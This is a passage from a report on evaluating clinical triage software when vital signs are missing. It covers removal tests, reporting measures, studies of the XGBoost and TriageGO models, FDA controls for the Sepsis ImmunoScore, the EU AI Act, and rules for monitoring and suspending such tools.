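Six vital signs can be missing in 63 combinations, but most of these are rare. Testers can remove each sign on its own, then remove the combinations that are often missing from the hospital's records. In the Beijing department described earlier, that would mean removing blood pressure, pulse and oxygen saturation together. Testers should also include records with no vital signs, which may belong to the sickest patients.

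The most useful test is to blank only abnormal readings and count how often the program assigns a lower urgency. For example, breathing 25 or more times a minute scores 3 NEWS2 points. If a program adds up only the recorded points, blanking that rate lowers the response for every such patient whose true score is between 3 and 9. Patients who score 10 or more still reach the emergency threshold of 7. Removing readings at random would partly hide this effect, because most readings are normal and deleting a normal reading doesn't change the score.

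A program can pass without estimating the missing rate, either by keeping the original category or by withholding a final category and prompting for the reading.

Testers should also blank normal readings and count how often the program raises the patient's urgency. A program that escalates every patient with a missing reading would score perfectly when abnormal readings are blanked, but it would overwhelm the department.

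### Varying the reason for the gap

The same patient should get a different response when the reason for the gap changes. For a patient with no usable oxygen saturation, testers could change only that entry:

| Entry for oxygen saturation | The program passes if it |
|---|---|
| Blank, with no reason | Asks whether anyone tried to measure it |
| Not attempted | Asks a named nurse to measure it |
| No working equipment | Marks the result as incomplete and asks for another device |
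| Attempted with working equipment, no reading | Tells staff to call a clinician immediately |
| Refused | Asks staff to talk to the patient and offer again |
| "Sats 91%" in a typed note | Finds the reading, or asks someone to look for it |
| 0, stored by the database for a blank | Treats the value as missing |
| 97%, measured yesterday | Marks the reading as out of date |

If "not attempted" and "attempted, no reading" produce the same output, the program isn't using the reason the reading is missing. Testers should also replace some true temperatures with 36.0°C, a value Oxford staff appear to have often invented. No program can reliably detect an individual invented value, but this test shows how much harm such values could do.

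### What to report

An overall accuracy figure can hide a dangerous result for one vital sign, so testers should report four measures separately for each pattern of missing data.

| Measure | What to calculate | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | The share of patients needing urgent care whom the program placed too low | Dividing by all patients makes the rate look small |
| Over-triage | The share of patients who could wait whom the program placed too high | A low rate may come from missing sick patients |
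| Calibration | How many patients had the outcome, compared with how many the program predicted | Errors in two patterns can cancel out in the total |
| Deferral | The share of patients for whom the program withheld a final category | A program that defers on everyone never under-triages |

In the earlier example, a model filled in a normal respiratory rate. Among 1,000 patients whose rate was filled in this way, it would predict seven deteriorations, but 29 would happen. The model's overall calibration could still look good if most patients had complete records.

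Evaluating deferral requires a second figure, the share of deferred patients who turned out to be seriously ill. It also helps to count unnecessary deferrals, where no possible reading of the missing vital sign could have changed the response.

Testers also need to choose the reference answer carefully, because nurses' ESI levels are often wrong. For NEWS2, they can use the score from the complete record. For other programs, they can use outcomes such as admission to intensive care, or have several clinicians judge each case without seeing the program's answer.

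Test results are less certain for rare patterns of missing vital signs because few patients have them. If a program misses none of 20 seriously ill patients with no temperature reading, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. With 300 such patients and no misses, the upper limit would be about 1%. Each miss rate should therefore be reported with the number of patients tested. The hospital should also decide what results it will accept before it sees them.

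### A benchmark with only early information

A test can also overstate a model's performance by giving the model information that nobody has at triage. In *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage*, Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden (2026) trained several kinds of model to predict death in hospital, using only information from a patient's first hour in the emergency department. Their data covered 10,000 adults from MIMIC-IV-ED, a public database of emergency visits.

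One version of each model could use blood tests, the patient's complaint and other observations as well as vital signs. Another had only vital signs, the level of consciousness and simple indicators of breathing problems and oxygen treatment, as might be the case after a disaster with many casualties. The researchers then removed vital signs and retrained the models. These are the results for XGBoost, the tree-based program described earlier:

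| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything available in the first hour | 0.809 |
| Vital signs, consciousness, breathing and oxygen indicators | 0.750 |
| Heart rate removed | 0.599 |
| Oxygen saturation removed | 0.598 |
| Temperature removed | 0.591 |
| Systolic pressure removed | 0.588 |
| Respiratory rate removed | 0.586 |
| Respiratory rate alone | 0.602 |
| Heart rate alone | 0.542 |

The fall from 0.809 to 0.750 is modest, which suggests that a triage model can be useful without blood tests. The removal results are much harder to interpret. Solaiman and colleagues describe the decline as "graceful", but removing any one vital sign eliminated more than half of the model's advantage over guessing. Respiratory rate alone also performed slightly better than the sets with one sign removed.

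The researchers don't explain the pattern, but it may have arisen because the removal tests also dropped the consciousness and oxygen indicators, which were among the model's most influential inputs. The differences between the five signs are about the same size as the variation between repeated tests, so the table is weak evidence about which sign matters most.

Results for a second outcome, transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, look more plausible. The researchers measured these by average precision, which is higher when a model finds more of the true cases with fewer false alarms. It was 0.719 with all the vital signs and between 0.678 and 0.701 with one removed. Removing systolic pressure lowered it the most.

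Even a clear ranking would not show how a working program handles a missing reading. A model retrained without respiratory rate can adapt to its loss, but a program in use has already learned to rely on it. A hospital therefore has to test the finished program with that reading left blank.

The patients were also much sicker than those in an ordinary triage queue. About 12% died in hospital and 45% went to intensive care within a day. Everyone had at least one complete set of vital signs during the visit. For each sign, about 6–8% of patients had no value from the first hour, and the researchers filled these gaps with the average.

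### Testing by age and patient group

A program can treat everyone with a given gap in their records the same way and still harm one group more than another. Suppose it under-triages 6% of urgent patients with complete records and 12% of those with a gap. If 10% of the urgent patients in one group have a gap, the group's overall under-triage rate is 6.6%. In a group where 30% have a gap, it is 7.8%. Testers should therefore report, for each group, how often records have gaps and how the program performs on those records.

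Age is the clearest reason to report test results separately for different groups of patients. Most injured babies in the Japanese ambulance records had no blood pressure recorded, so tests done mainly on adults may rarely include a gap that is normal for babies. Newborns, toddlers, older children and people over 75 need separate results, as do patients who have trouble communicating, because vital signs changed nurses' decisions more often for them.

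The best direct study of missing data and race in a triage model concerns medical history. In *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance* (2023), Teeple, Smith and colleagues studied a version of TriageGO, which several US emergency departments use, with data from 61,782 emergency visits by Black and non-Hispanic White adults at Johns Hopkins Hospital. The model predicts the risks of hospital admission, an emergency procedure and a critical outcome (death in hospital or direct admission to intensive care), then converts these risks into a triage level.

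One of the model's inputs is the problem list, where staff record a patient's medical conditions. The model stores a missing entry as zero, whether the patient doesn't have the condition or nobody has recorded it. To estimate the effect of these gaps, the researchers ran the model once with the list as it stood at triage and once with the fuller list from the end of the visit.

The fuller list raised the AUROC by 0.027 to 0.058, with no significant difference between the two groups. The effect on missed cases was larger than those figures suggest:

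| Prediction of hospital admission | Black patients | Non-Hispanic White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions missed, list at triage | 41.7% | 38.5% |
| Admissions missed, fuller list | 27.3% | 22.6% |
| False alarms, list at triage | 19.9% | 26.4% |
| False alarms, fuller list | 22.6% | 31.6% |

False alarms rose more among White patients, and some other measures also changed slightly more in that group. The fall in missed cases did not differ significantly between the groups. Teeple and colleagues conclude that gaps in the problem list probably don't cause large racial differences in this model's performance.

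That conclusion covers only gaps that staff later filled, because the method can't measure the effect of conditions nobody recorded. About 36% of visits in each group began with an empty problem list. By the end of the visit, the list was still empty for 24% of Black patients' visits and 20% of White patients' visits. Black patients more often left before anyone saw them or went home from the emergency department, so staff had less opportunity to fill in their histories. The fuller list may also include illnesses that began after triage, although the results held when the researchers excluded late entries for sepsis and sudden kidney failure from the update.

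The study did not test missing vital signs, because the researchers excluded everyone without a full set at triage. They also excluded children and patients with psychiatric complaints. A hospital could reuse their method to compare a program's first output with its output after staff enter a late respiratory rate.

### What the FDA required for sepsis software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed missing data in its decision on Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. The software estimates the risk that an adult has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. Staff may use it only when they suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, so it does not triage every patient who arrives.

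When the FDA (2024) authorised the software, it listed "missing inputs" among the risks to health, because they could delay treatment or make it ineffective. It also set "special controls", which are conditions that all software of this type must meet:

| Area | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Clinical testing | Use representative patients and the range of data quality likely in real use; justify the reference diagnosis and performance goals; report results by site and patient group; keep training and test data separate; report all adverse events |
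| Non-clinical testing | Test errors in the inputs, repeatability, missing inputs, and whether risk rises with the score |
| Software | Verify and validate the software and analyse its hazards |
| Users | Show that staff can use it safely and interpret the results correctly |
| Display | Give staff the information they need to interpret the output |
| Labelling | Describe the data, results, inputs, outputs and system requirements; name the situations and groups in which it may do worse; warn against relying on it alone or using it to monitor treatment |
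| After launch | Monitor performance, look for the causes of changes and tell users how well it currently performs |

The controls require a missing-input analysis but don't specify which inputs to remove or how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. They apply to sepsis software, so a general triage program would not automatically have to meet them, but they are still a good checklist for a hospital buying one.

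### The Sepsis ImmunoScore's missing-data tests

According to the FDA's decision summary, republished by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, the software can use 22 inputs and requires 12 of them, including temperature, heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. If any required value is missing, the screen shows "Result Pending" and lists what staff still need to order or wait for. After three and a half hours without the value, it shows "No Result".

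In one task of a usability study, 30 doctors, nurses and other clinicians had to show that they knew what to do when there was no result. All of them passed. But they had been trained and were looking at a still image during a video call, so the study doesn't show what a busy nurse would do.

The other ten inputs are age and nine blood results. If one is missing, the software predicts it from the recorded inputs. Prenosis tested this in two ways. It first compared three groups of patients: those missing no optional inputs, those missing one or two, and those missing three or more. In all three groups, the share of patients with sepsis rose from each risk category to the next.

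These groups contained different kinds of patient, though. Of the patients with every input, 30% had sepsis, compared with 13% of those missing three or more. The comparison therefore can't show how the filled-in values affected any one patient.

The second test can. Prenosis took 305 patients with complete data, 90 of whom had sepsis, and recalculated their scores with five or all ten optional inputs filled in. The table shows where the patients with sepsis ended up:

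| Risk category | All inputs recorded | Five filled in | All ten filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Medium | 12 | 20 | 26 |
| High | 66 | 56 | 50 |
| Very high | 10 | 10 | 6 |

When all ten inputs were missing and had to be filled in, 222 of the 305 patients stayed in the same category, 76 moved down, which is the dangerous direction, and seven moved up. This is an extreme case, because no real patient in the data lacked more than seven inputs.

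The FDA concludes in its summary that the software still met its goals in this test. One goal was that the 95% intervals for the sepsis rate in the medium and very high categories should not overlap. The published intervals do overlap, at 24.0–46.5% for medium and 26.2–87.8% for very high. Much of the width of the very high interval is due to there being only ten patients left in that category. Even meeting the goal would not have ruled out a fourfold rise in the number of patients with sepsis rated low.

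Prenosis also simulated measurement errors, such as a respiratory rate off by a few breaths a minute. The AUROC stayed at 0.81, but individual scores near the border between medium and high typically varied by about 6 points out of 100, enough to move some patients across it.

None of this tests the software on patients with a missing vital sign, because it does not score them. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (2026) covers a larger group of 6,027 adults with suspected infection. A hospital still has to find out how many of its own patients would get no score, and what staff do for them in the meantime.

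### The January 2026 guidance on decision support

Some software that advises clinicians falls outside the FDA's rules for medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains where the agency draws the line. The guidance is final but not legally binding. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
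2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its advice independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The fourth criterion covers missing data. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA recommends that the output show "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". In one example, software that suggests treatments for kidney failure alerts the doctor if expected information is missing from the record.

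Most triage software does not become exempt from FDA device regulation just by showing users which vital signs are missing. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion for exemption, because the user is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. It adds that people are more likely to rely on automated advice when a decision is urgent. The agency's examples of regulated devices include an alarm for sepsis or stroke, and software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration.

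A single set of vital signs usually counts as medical information, while hourly readings count as a pattern. A triage program that uses one set could therefore meet the first criterion but still be a device because triage decisions are urgent. The FDA has relaxed its approach to software that makes a single recommendation, but only if the software meets the other criteria.

The law firm Covington points out that the 2022 version also excluded time-critical software, under the third criterion instead of the fourth, so little has changed in practice. It adds that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical" or directly addressed how AI products could meet the criteria. Software that sorts patients in an emergency department seems clearly time-critical, and a developer should ask the FDA before assuming that a program is exempt.

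### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. A triage program may fit both descriptions, so its developer would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

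Article 10 requires developers to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also look for gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and plan how to deal with them.

A duty to use "complete" data could encourage developers to delete every record with a missing vital sign, leaving a dataset that no longer represents the emergency department. Because the duty depends on the system's intended purpose, a better reading is that data for a triage program should include incomplete records like those it will process in use.

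Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. The Act sets no maximum rate of under-triage. A developer could state a single accuracy figure based on complete records, so a hospital should ask for separate results for each pattern of missing vital signs.

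Under Article 26, hospitals must also monitor a high-risk system while they use it. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

### Monitoring gaps after launch

A hospital can first run the program while staff triage as usual without seeing its results. This shows whether the live data feed produces gaps that the test records didn't have. Once staff start using the program, four kinds of figure are worth tracking.

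**Gap rates.** The hospital should count missing readings by vital sign, site, shift and reason. The department in the earlier example misses the respiratory rate in 40 of its 200 patients a day, and chance alone would rarely push that number above 57. At the same rate, a night shift with 60 patients would average 12 missing readings, with a limit of about 21. Real counts vary more than this calculation assumes, because one busy hour affects many patients, so the hospital should adjust these limits to fit its own records.

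A sudden fall in missing vital signs also needs checking. Staff may have started measuring everyone, or a new form may have made the field compulsory and led them to invent values. A sharp rise in the number of temperatures recorded as exactly 36.0°C would suggest the second explanation. Even a real improvement in measurement can make the model less accurate, through the missingness shift described earlier.

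Time to completion should run from when staff save the incomplete set of vital signs to when they take the missing reading, not when they type it in. The figures must include patients who never get the reading. If 80 of 100 patients get it after a median of six minutes and 20 never do, that median describes only the 80.

When a missing vital sign is recorded later, staff can compare the program's provisional triage category with the final one and count how often the first was too low. This tests the program within days, without waiting for data on deaths. It doesn't cover patients whose vital sign is never recorded, and a reading taken an hour later may reflect a real change in the patient.

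The hospital should track deaths, intensive care admissions and unplanned returns among patients triaged on incomplete data, and compare them with those of similar patients who had complete data. Clinicians should also review a random sample of cases, including patients the program rated as low urgency, because deaths are too rare for a weekly check and good care after a correct warning can make the warning look false.

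Prenosis plans to analyse the Sepsis ImmunoScore's performance yearly at first, or once it has at least 750 orders. That may be a reasonable schedule for checking outcomes, but it is far too slow for catching missing data, because a software update can empty a field overnight. Under a separate plan, the company will compare the distribution and availability of the inputs with those of an earlier period. If they have drifted, it will notify users, switch the software to "non-clinical use" or turn off access, and look for the cause.

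### When to suspend the tool

Before launch, while nobody depends on the program yet, the hospital should write down what would make it suspend the program. It should also name someone on every shift who can switch the program off. The numbers below are examples that the hospital will need to adjust to local conditions.

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| The program gives a low category after an unobtainable reading | Suspend it immediately |
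| It shows an invented reading, or another patient's | Suspend it immediately |
| A vital sign disappears from the data feed | Suspend all scores that use it |
| A patient rated low on incomplete data dies or suffers serious harm | Stop scoring incomplete records until clinicians have reviewed the case |
| More than 5% of provisional low categories prove too low in a week | Stop giving provisional low categories |
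| A gap rate exceeds its limit for three shifts in a row | Look for the cause and repeat the removal tests |
| More than 10% of missing readings pass their deadline in a week | Review staffing and equipment, and stop lowering anyone's urgency on incomplete data |
| The supplier changes the model, prompt or data connection | Repeat the removal tests before staff use the new version |

If the fault is in the risk score, a hospital can suspend the score and still let the software list missing readings and remind nurses to take them. If the data feed has failed, that list may also be wrong, and staff should go back to paper or another working record. Staff need occasional practice at triaging without the program, because otherwise a hospital may hesitate to switch it off when it most needs to.
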